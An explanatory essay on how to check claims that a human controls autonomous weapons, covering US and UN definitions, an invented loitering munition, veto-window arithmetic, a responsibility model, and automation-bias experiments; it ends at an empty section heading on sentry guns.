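# Claims about human control of autonomous weapons, and how they can be checked

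## Where a person can sit, and four kinds of claim about it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Warships have carried guns of this kind since around 1980, because an incoming missile leaves a crew too little time to aim. Manufacturers have since built similar functions into sentry guns for borders and bases, loitering munitions (flying weapons that wait over an area, then dive into a target and explode), and small drones with software that recognises vehicles in a camera image. Related software only recommends targets to officers, who then send aircraft or artillery against them.

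Governments, armed forces and manufacturers usually respond to worries about autonomous weapons by saying that a person approves each attack or can stop it. The common shorthand is that a human is "in the loop". This assurance matters legally, because the laws of war place duties on states and people and none on machines, and it matters to anyone near the target. It is hard to check because outsiders seldom see the operator's screen, and because the shorthand covers several different claims, some of which can be true of a weapon while others are false. Telling them apart requires looking closely at what happens in a single attack.

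### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of force against one target or group of targets, from detection to impact. In an invented example, a crew launches a loitering munition called the Plover from a truck. It circles over a stretch of road for up to forty minutes, sending video to an operator by radio.

| Step | What happens on the Plover | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
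| Detect | The camera and software pick out a moving shape | Watch the same video |
| Track | Software follows the shape from frame to frame | Follow it by hand, or drop it |
| Identify | Software labels the shape "armoured vehicle" and attaches a confidence score | Check the label against the picture and other reports |
| Select | One tracked object becomes the target | Pick it, or accept the one that the software proposes |
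| Approve | The attack on that target gets a go-ahead | Consent, refuse or wait |
| Fire | The munition begins its dive | Give the command, or leave the timing to software |
| Abort | The munition breaks off before impact | Send the command, if the radio still works and time remains |

Real weapons don't always fit the steps in the table. A gun has no abort step once the rounds have left the barrel, whereas the operator of a slow munition may have many seconds to call off its dive. An operator can sometimes select and approve a target with a single button press. People also choose the search area, load a list of vehicle types and launch the weapon well before an engagement begins. Somebody always does these things, so a person is always involved in some sense, and much of the argument is over whether such early involvement should count as human control.

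Gubrud and Altmann (2013) divided an engagement along similar lines in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants limits on military robots. Under one of their definitions, a weapon is autonomous if it performs any of the steps independently of human action, and fully autonomous if it performs all of them. Counting any step would cover a lot of old technology, and they proposed that a treaty list exceptions such as proximity fuses, mines and heat-seeking missiles.

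### Consent, veto, or neither

Most of the debate uses a coarser scheme, which ignores the early steps and asks only about approval and abort.

A person is *in the loop* when the weapon fires only if that person approves the attack (consent). A person is *on the loop* when the weapon fires unless that person stops it (veto). People are *out of the loop* when the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets and nobody can approve or stop the attack.

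If the operator does nothing, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio or because they are looking at another screen, a weapon that needs consent holds its fire, while one subject to a veto attacks. A veto also has a time limit. The veto window runs from when the operator is told of an attack until the last moment it can still be stopped, and on a fast weapon it can be very short.

A single weapon can often work in more than one of these ways. A *mode* is a setting, often in software, that determines which steps need a person. The Plover has three modes. In one, it waits for approval before attacking. In another, it announces an attack and dives eight seconds later unless the operator cancels. In the last, it attacks without requesting approval.

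### The American definitions

The most cited official categories come from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, describes the new version as the directive's first major update.

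The 2023 glossary calls a weapon system autonomous if, "once activated", it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A *semi-autonomous* weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes the human as out of the loop for autonomous systems, on the loop for operator-supervised systems, and in the loop for semi-autonomous systems.

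The match is only approximate, because the Pentagon defines operator supervision as the power to end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is weaker than a veto over each one. A gun that its crew could shut down only after one wrong shot might still qualify, depending on what damage the Pentagon counts as unacceptable.

The boundary of the semi-autonomous category is also imprecise. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the only objects in the seeker's view when it switches on are ones the operator has selected. The same missile fired with careless procedures would fit the category badly, so the label depends partly on how people use the weapon. An operator may also select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave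 the missile to pick one of them. But the drafters ruled out general types of target, such as a model of tank, so a Plover with orders to attack any armoured vehicle on the road counts as autonomous.

The word "intended" adds a further difficulty, because it makes a weapon's classification as semi-autonomous depend on what its developers and users mean it to do. An outsider could not determine that by examining the hardware. The classification matters because purely semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review that the Directive requires for many autonomous ones.

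These definitions nearly changed in 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that on 5 June President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the Directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline fell in early September, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December, so the January 2023 wording is the one to work from.

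### What counts as selecting a target

All of these definitions depend on the verb "select". A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator selects the target and autonomous if the weapon does. The 2012 glossary defined target selection as the "determination" that a target or a specific group of targets "is to be engaged". Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that this doesn't settle what an operator must do in practice to select a target. They asked whether the operator must move a cursor over the target's image, whether saying "Go" is enough if the screen shows only one candidate, and whether a conscious decision alone would be enough with a brain-computer interface.

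The problem arises with the Plover. Its software has found, followed and labelled a truck, drawn a box around it, and prompted the operator to decide whether to attack. The operator presses "yes". The Directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, cue the operator to them and prioritize selected targets, as long as the operator keeps the decision to select. If the press counts as selecting, the Plover in this mode is semi-autonomous, even though software did everything leading up to the press. If it does not count, the Plover is an autonomous weapon that needs the operator's consent to attack, a combination the glossary does not define.

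In 2023 the Pentagon redefined target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". This does not answer the question and may make matters slightly worse. The earlier word, "determination", suggested a judgment that force should follow. "Identification" is also the name of a step that the Directive expressly lets software perform, so only the words "for engagement" now distinguish selection from that step. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found that key terms remained ambiguous, and called the new Directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. The 2023 definitions refer to an "operator" where the 2012 text said "human operator", but the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

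Gubrud and Altmann's remedy was to specify the physical act. A treaty could require the operator to take an unmistakable, affirmative action to select a target whenever there is any ambiguity about which one is meant, and then another to start the attack. They also wanted the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to be obliged to hold fire otherwise. This standard is far more demanding than requiring a button press, and it would rule out the Plover's prompt unless the operator could tell from the raw video or another source what the truck was.

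### The international text

States that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been working in Geneva on their own shared description of lethal autonomous weapons systems, through a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS). The group entered its 2026 meetings with a draft dated 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025). It describes such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

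The wording was provisional because the group treated no part of the text as having consensus until all of it did. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised rolling text from June 2026, two drafts of the group's final report, and the report itself, which came after the closing session of 31 August to 4 September.

The December draft has three verbs where the American Directive has two. Read strictly, it would not cover a weapon whose operator must confirm the identity of every object, even if software then chose among the confirmed objects and attacked. But the draft rules out the common defence that a human operator set the parameters of the target, so the Plover's crew could not take their system out of the category by pointing out that they had loaded the list of vehicle types. The American phrase "once activated" has a similar effect, because whatever people did before activation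 does not count in the test.

The two texts may also differ on what counts as part of a weapon. For example, one program might choose a target and send its coordinates to a separate drone, which flies there and strikes. CSIS argues that people still read the Directive with the drone or munition in mind, and that an updated definition should cover any software that can select and engage, whether it runs on the munition or commands it from elsewhere. The Geneva wording, with its "combination" of weapons and components, already seems to cover this arrangement. Neither text resolves the problem with "select", which the Geneva draft does not define.

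The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. Its measures include a responsible chain of command and limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system can undertake autonomously. States should also make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Limiting the number of autonomous engagements implies that some are allowed, and the "and/or" appears to allow a self-destruct timer to replace an operator's off switch. A state could probably satisfy the call for human judgement and control even if nobody approved an individual attack or was able to stop it.

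The American standard is similar. The Directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its policy section does not require a person to approve each engagement. A government can therefore declare that its weapons meet either standard without disclosing whether a person is in the loop, on it or out of it. There are reasons for this looseness. Missile defences could hardly work if a person had to approve every interception, and a commander who confines a weapon to an empty patch of sea for ten minutes may control its effects better than an operator who approves strikes in a crowded town. But the commander then controls the conditions of attacks, which should not be mistaken for control over each attack.

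### Four claims in one phrase

"A human is in the loop" can express at least four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A claim about *capability* concerns whether the weapon can attack without approval in any mode, including modes the maker has left switched off. The evidence is in the design, the software and the test results.

A claim about *rules* concerns what law, policy and orders permit. Evidence for it comes from directives, manuals and rules of engagement, many of them secret. Even when a policy is public, outsiders may not be able to learn how it has been applied, such as how the Pentagon has classified a given drone. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about the Directive's review process, said the department could not comment on it for any particular weapon.

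A claim about the *mode* concerns which setting the crew had chosen. A log, a photograph of the console or the crew's testimony might establish it.

Finally, a claim about the *event* concerns whether a particular person approved a given attack, or received a warning in time to stop it and was able to do so. Such a claim can be checked only with evidence from that attack.

For the Plover, the answer can differ for each kind of claim. It is built to attack with consent, subject to a veto, or with neither, so its capability covers all three arrangements. The army that bought it has a standing order that an operator must approve every strike, so the rules require consent. A crew that expects jamming, and has lost targets while waiting for a slow radio link, switches to the mode with the eight-second countdown, which gives the operator only a veto. The software finds a truck and begins the countdown,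 but the jamming has already started and the warning never reaches the operator's screen. The Plover then attacks without anyone having approved the strike or had a chance to stop it.

The next day, an army spokesperson can truthfully say that the army's policy keeps a human in the loop, and the manufacturer can truthfully say that the Plover supports human approval, though neither mentions the truck.

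Real statements mix the claims similarly. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, a Defense Department official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The words "has always been" make this a claim about every event so far. The official supports it only with a set of rules, and those rules define weapons that attack without further operator input and set out how to get them approved. The official may have meant something weaker and more plausible, perhaps that a person launches every weapon and answers for its use.

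Rules also change, so a claim about them needs a date. An assurance that was accurate under one policy might not be accurate under the next. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a Pentagon order from earlier in 2026 requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and noted that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

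Establishing one of these claims tells us very little about the others. Orders don't establish which mode a crew used, because crews disobey orders or receive exceptions. The mode doesn't establish what happened in a particular attack, because links fail and people press buttons without looking. An attack can also involve more human judgment than its mode suggests, as when an operator studies a truck for ten minutes and decides that it is a fair target before letting a countdown run out. The one strong inference is from the absence of a capability. If a weapon physically cannot fire without a signal from an operator, and it fires, then somebody sent that signal, whatever the orders were, barring malfunction or forgery. But the absence of a capability is very hard to prove. Gubrud and Altmann thought that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one could be as simple as flipping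 a software switch, and that verifying the absence of such an option was "virtually impossible".

### Reasons to overstate autonomy, and to understate it

Sellers and armies speak to several audiences, so their statements about human control are biased in different directions. A reader therefore cannot correct for the bias by always adjusting the same way.

Sellers have a reason to exaggerate autonomy because customers will pay for it. A remotely piloted drone is useless once jamming cuts its radio link, so buyers want one that can complete its mission alone. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. Armies can also gain from exaggerating autonomy if doing so deters an enemy or impresses whoever approves the budget.

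The same organisations have reasons to play autonomy down. An exporter needs licences and has to reassure investors. Campaigners know this, and UNODA's programme for the September 2026 session in Geneva includes an event on autonomous weapons "in conversation with investors", organised by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Armies must answer to legislatures, allies and courts, and they may prefer that an enemy not know what a weapon can do unaided. In the United States, a programme office that can describe its weapon as semi-autonomous avoids a layer of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials. None of this proves that any particular office has been misleading. But a company could call the same drone "autonomous" at a trade fair and "human-controlled" before a parliamentary committee, and defend both descriptions, because the sales pitch is about capability and the testimony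 is about rules or modes.

Disinterested analysts encounter the same ambiguity. CSIS complains of "marketing noise" and judges that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, meaning one that takes a goal and then plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike. Yet the same paper calls a Russian drone, the V2U, "fully autonomous", and later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These passages are hard to reconcile unless "autonomous" means different things in them. The end-to-end standard is also much higher than the Directive's, which requires only that a weapon select and engage targets. A drone that follows a fixed route and then picks its own target could fail the CSIS test and still be an autonomous weapon system under American policy.

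As a rough rule, such statements deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest. A maker that warns its customers of a mode in which the weapon attacks unattended is more credible on that point than a maker that boasts of one to investors. Similarly, an army that admits a strike went ahead without approval is more credible than one that denies it.

### What catalogues built from brochures can establish

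Most of the evidence on capability is in private hands, so researchers have tried to assemble what is public. In 2017 Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which drew on a dataset of 381 military systems, armed and unarmed. Using open sources, they recorded which functions of each system had some autonomy, and separated targeting from mobility, intelligence and other tasks. This is more sensible than classifying a whole weapon as autonomous or not, because a drone's ability to land by itself doesn't show who approves its attacks.

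Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts later built narrower and more detailed catalogues. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) covers 28 air defence systems, and *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) covers 24 loitering munitions. Both rely on public material, such as manufacturers' descriptions and the defence press, and pay particular attention to the tasks left to the operator.

These catalogues let a reader compare weapons from many countries on the same questions and see which functions makers were willing to advertise at a given date. But a brochure can support only a claim about capability, because its writers do not know what orders the buyer will issue, which mode a crew will choose, or whether the radio will work. Trade journalists may add reports from exercises and wars, but much of what they print about a weapon's functions comes from the maker, so two sources that agree may both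 be repeating the maker.

Even on capability, brochures are better evidence for some conclusions than for others. A maker that advertises a mode for attacking without approval has publicly committed itself to saying that the mode exists, although it may be exaggerating how well the mode works. A maker that advertises "man-in-the-loop" control has shown only that a mode requiring consent is available. The Plover's maker could print that phrase on the brochure's cover in good faith, since one of the weapon's three modes does wait for approval. A researcher who coded the weapon from the cover alone would then record a human in the loop. A later software update could also add a mode that no edition of the brochure mentions.

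## What an operator needs in order to stop an attack

A maker can put an abort button on a console without giving the operator a real chance to use it. An operator can veto a particular attack only if they have all of the following at once: information about the target that does not come from the weapon's own software, enough time to use that information, a working means of stopping the weapon, the authority to use it, and some readiness to disagree with the machine. Most of the same conditions apply when the weapon needs the operator's consent to attack, though an operator who lacks time or a radio link can at least refuse by doing nothing.

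### What it looks like when a condition is missing

Suppose the Plover, the invented loitering munition, draws a box around a grey smudge on the road and labels it "armoured vehicle, 94%". An operator who can see only the smudge has nothing to check the label against, and can only decide whether to trust the software in general. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask whether a person who acts on a system's indication, without any independent source, should be held responsible for the resulting harm. Watching the same camera feed that the software analyses is a weak check, since the dust or poor light that misled the software may also mislead a person. A report from a soldier who can see the road is more independent and so a much stronger check.

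Lack of time is easier to recognise. The warning appears, the operator starts to read it, and the weapon fires before the operator finishes. In milder cases the operator has time to press a button but not to look at anything first, so any veto would be a guess.

The means of stopping a weapon can fail at any point between the operator and the warhead. For example, the console may register that the operator pressed "abort" while the munition, now behind a ridge, receives nothing. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, delay and intermittent signals among the difficulties of moving even a surgical robot from a civilian hospital to a military one, and with a weapon, an enemy is usually trying to jam the link as well. Delay matters even when the link holds. If the video takes a second to arrive and the command takes another second to go back,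 the operator is judging a picture that is a second old, and the command reaches the weapon two seconds after the moment shown.

An operator may also have a working abort button but lack permission to use it. Orders may reserve the decision to hold fire for a superior on another radio network, or allow an abort only for listed reasons, such as a friendly aircraft nearby. Douer and Meyer describe a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which people have a duty but lack the power to carry it out. Australian military doctrine, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, lists responsibility, authority and accountability together as things a commander has. A junior operator could easily end up with only the accountability. Even operators with formal permission to abort may hesitate to use it if their commander reprimands people for missing targets but never for attacking the wrong ones.

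An operator's unwillingness to disagree with the machine is the hardest failure to see from outside, because the log looks the same whether the operator studied the picture for eight seconds and agreed or agreed by reflex. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag.

Meeting one condition well doesn't make up for failing another. An operator with an hour to decide, a perfect link and full authority still cannot judge whether to veto an attack if the software's label is the only information about the target. The conditions also have to be checked in different ways. Engineers can test the link and calculate the time, and written orders show who officially has authority. The best way to find out whether operators would disagree with a machine is to test them with one that is sometimes wrong.

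### The veto window in seconds

When a weapon defends against something flying towards it, a short calculation gives the longest veto window that the situation allows:

veto window = (detection range − last safe intercept range) ÷ closing speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

The difference between the two ranges is the distance over which the defender can act. Dividing it by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap between threat and defender shrinks, gives the time available. The system spends some of that time tracking the object before it can show the operator anything definite. It must then launch the interceptor early enough to reach the threat at the last safe point.

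Suppose that a ship's radar detects a missile at 25 km and the ship must hit it by the time it is 1 km away. Tracking takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 15. A missile closing at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, covers the 24 km in roughly 35 seconds, which leaves the operator about 10 seconds after tracking and flight are subtracted. A missile closing at 290 metres per second takes about 83 seconds, which leaves the operator about 58 seconds.

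Small changes in the inputs greatly affect how much time the operator has. If the faster missile flies so low that the radar first detects it at 18 km, the operator has no time left.

These figures rest on two generous assumptions, that the operator learns of the threat the instant tracking ends and that the system waits until the last possible moment to fire. A system that fires as soon as it has a track gives the operator less time. A crew that wants time for a second shot if the first misses must also fire earlier, and the ten seconds are too short for another fifteen-second flight. However, a crew that can destroy its interceptor in mid-air can still stop the attack during part of the flight.

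Ten seconds may be enough to press a button, but it is little time to identify an object. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which members of the public had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In practice rounds without a time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. Military radar operators have far more training, but they would also have to notice the alert, decide whether it was plausible and find the control.

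In missile defence, the incoming missile's distance and speed limit how long an operator has to stop an attack. For a weapon that searches for targets, the designer can often choose that time. The Plover dives eight seconds after announcing its attack, but its maker could have set the countdown to thirty seconds, since a parked truck does not require a faster attack. An army that says its operators have only a few seconds should therefore explain whether the threat or the software imposes the limit.

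When several targets appear at once, the operator has less time for each, because the time to stop the others runs down while the operator deals with the first. If each decision takes six seconds and all the missiles appear together, one operator in the illustration above could review nine of the slower missiles in 58 seconds, but only one of the faster ones in ten. Dividing those ten seconds equally among four fast missiles would leave about two and a half seconds for each. A system that needed consent would let the unreviewed missiles through, which is a strong practical reason for navies to prefer a veto. But a system with a veto fires at unreviewed targets, including anything it has mistaken for a missile. An officer working through a computer-generated list of targets also has limited time for each one, although there the pace of work sets the limit.

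Hepworth and colleagues argue against aiming to control each action a robot takes, partly because the number of robots per person is growing. They see "meaningful human control", a common phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, as a limiting idea that amounts to micromanaging the machine. They would rather have people command machines much as officers command subordinates, by setting the purpose, constraints and acceptable risk. This may be the only realistic way to defend against dozens of missiles, but a force that adopts it can no longer claim that someone can stop each attack.

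### How much the operator changes the outcome

An operator who could stop every attack might still rarely do so. Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, developed the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model to measure a person's causal responsibility, meaning how much they actually contribute to what the system does. Legal and moral responsibility are separate, and someone may carry the full legal blame for an outcome they barely influenced.

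The model uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event whose result is certain has an entropy of zero. The human share of an outcome is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system carries out, and H(Z) is the uncertainty about it. The Y terms stand for what the machine sensed, what it concluded and which action it selected. The numerator is therefore the uncertainty about the action that remains when all the Y terms are known. In the model, only the person can account for that remaining uncertainty. A score of 0 means the machine's processing fully determines the action, and a score of 1 means the action is independent of the machine.

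Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets while an operator chooses whether to engage. If Y is the machine's classification and X is the operator's choice, which the weapon always follows, the formula becomes

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

In an invented case, a machine classifies 1,000 objects, calling 500 targets and 500 non-targets. The operator overrules it ten times, refusing five attacks it proposes and ordering attacks on five objects it calls non-targets. The operator still engages 500 objects, so H(X) is one bit. Anyone who knows the machine's classification can predict the operator's choice 99% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. The human share is therefore 8%. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement.

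| How often the operator agrees with the machine | Uncertainty left (bits) | Human share of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 95% | 0.29 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 | 100% |

The bottom row shows a limitation of the measure, which captures an operator's influence but not the quality of their judgement. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would agree with it half the time and receive a perfect score. An operator who checked every object against an excellent independent source, and found the machine right 99% of the time, would score only 8%, the same as one who pressed "yes" all day apart from ten slips. The average also treats all decisions alike. If the machine's only mistaken proposals were five attacks on civilian buses, and the operator refused only those five, the operator would have stopped every wrongful attack that the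 machine proposed.

So a low score doesn't prove that the operator simply approved whatever the machine recommended. The model is more useful for predicting what a sensible operator would do with a given machine. Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is, shares its designers' priorities and has different evidence from the evidence the machine uses. In their main example, where a fifth of the objects are targets, the human share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero once the machine is more than three times as good. If both are equally good and quite accurate, the human share is between 40% and 60%.

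The operator matters more when the operator and the designers disagree about how bad different errors would be. For a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the human share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the operator and the designers set very different thresholds for firing. An operator who worries much more about killing civilians than the designers did should therefore defer less, even to a very accurate machine.

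Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their calculation supports the narrower claim that a person adds little on average when the machine sees better and the person has nothing of their own to contribute. They also find that requiring an operator's consent and allowing a veto can produce the same score, because their model leaves out time, as they acknowledge.

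### Experiments with wrong advice

ResQu's ideal operator relies on a machine exactly as much as its accuracy justifies. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed how far real people can depart from that by comparing students who monitored a simple flight simulator with and without a computer aid. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment.

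Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave six false instructions, which the gauges or the map contradicted.

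Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Missing something because the machine does not flag it is an error of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission by following an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (about 65%). Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

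The students guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so excessive trust in it does not fully explain their errors. Those who felt that it let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds, so part of the problem may be that people stop treating the task as theirs. Overall, students with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. A commander could reasonably adopt such an aid, but it would introduce new mistakes, concentrated in the cases where the machine was wrong.

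Professional experience does not remove the effect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports on simulator flights in which pilots were reminded that five other indicators of a fire were available, then received a false engine-fire message. Nearly all shut down the engine, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They did not apply this sound standard during the flights, which is a reason to be careful with operators' own accounts of how thoroughly they check.

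Time pressure can also increase reliance on a machine. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked volunteers at MIT to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. In the high-pressure version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes and left ninety seconds to replan. The odds of using the automation more often were twice as high under pressure (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42).

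The analysis covered only 16 people, most of them students, and it measured reliance on the computer rather than error. The computer's plans always met the hard constraints, and overall performance did not fall measurably. The best result under pressure came from someone who accepted the computer's plan and then improved one part of it. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that people rely on the computer more when they are in a hurry. Whether that is dangerous depends on how good the computer is and whether people still have time to check its work.

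In a 2024 study in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn tested a task closer to target identification on a much larger sample. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Russia, China, the United States and several U.S. allies. After practice rounds, participants classified ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

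Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted chance of changing their answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

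The differences are fairly small, and switching is an imperfect measure of bias. Many participants were close to guessing, so they may have been wise to take advice, and the main results combine switches towards right answers with switches towards wrong ones. Skill also mattered, as people who got every practice round right switched on an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. An operator who can do the task alone seems better placed to resist the machine, so readiness to disagree again seems linked to having independent information.

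### Whether training and design help

The evidence partly supports defenders of human control, who reply that armed forces do not put students or random members of the public at the controls, and that training, better interfaces and experience can reduce automation bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

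Military training may not explain this encouragingly large gap. The cadets were more accurate from the start, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%. They also knew more about AI, included more men and took the test three years after the public did. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. But their design does not let them separate the effect of military training from the effects of selection into West Point or three more years of public exposure to AI.

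Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when told that testing was unfinished. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in an army whose test reports are reliable. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct. Cadets who respond to such descriptions could also be swayed by a seller's unreliable assurances.

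Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious case of the opposite problem, algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. They counted anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the number of trials is about what one would expect if they included rounds in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer.

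The experiment in Skitka's report tested training more directly, because it assigned 144 students, working alone or in pairs, to different instructions. Those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of the aid's six false instructions, while those with ordinary training followed 3.84. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Having a second crew member did not help either. None of the measures reduced errors of omission.

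A rule to always check, an on-screen reminder and a second person checking are common safeguards that are easy to introduce and look good in a policy document, but they had no measurable effect in this study. Training that explained the specific mistake worked better, though students who received it still followed more than two in five of the false instructions.

Knowledge of AI may improve the quality of switching as well as its frequency. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the cockpit design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. It finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained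 pilots, and that each philosophy carries its own risks. CSET also recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. An interface can probably help most by showing the evidence behind a label, since a warning to be careful gives the operator nothing new to check.

### How far the results carry over to combat

The percentages from these experiments do not transfer to combat. A student who presses the wrong button loses nothing, and someone deciding whether to kill people may check more carefully. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which researchers tried to make the stakes feel real. They first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then sorted ambiguous images into enemies and civilians, received random advice from an AI agent, and chose whether to launch a missile.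 But the researchers did not intend the task to model real military procedures, and a reminder cannot reproduce fatigue, fear or the pressure to protect one's own unit.

Several differences suggest that combat could be worse. Horowitz and Kahn's machine gave wrong advice at random, but a fielded system is likely to be right most of the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore be least prepared for a machine's mistakes when it rarely makes them. Habits also form across whole organisations. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two fatal accidents in 2003 partly to a practice of defaulting to automatic settings, citing John Hawley's work on Patriot missile crews among other sources.

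Other differences suggest that soldiers would do better, since they may practise a task for months, know the local situation and face legal consequences for mistakes. The West Point results are consistent with this, but cadets are not serving operators, and their task lasted minutes.

The effect appears among students, the public, cadets and pilots on quite different tasks, so its direction is more trustworthy than its size. Skitka's students had advantages that operators in combat often lack. Their gauges were always right, and they knew it. Nobody jammed their controls, and they could ignore the aid without a superior's permission. They still followed most of its false instructions. An army that relies on a veto therefore needs evidence that its own operators, using realistic equipment, reject a machine's mistakes in the time available.

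## Sentry guns: human approval as a setting that can be changed

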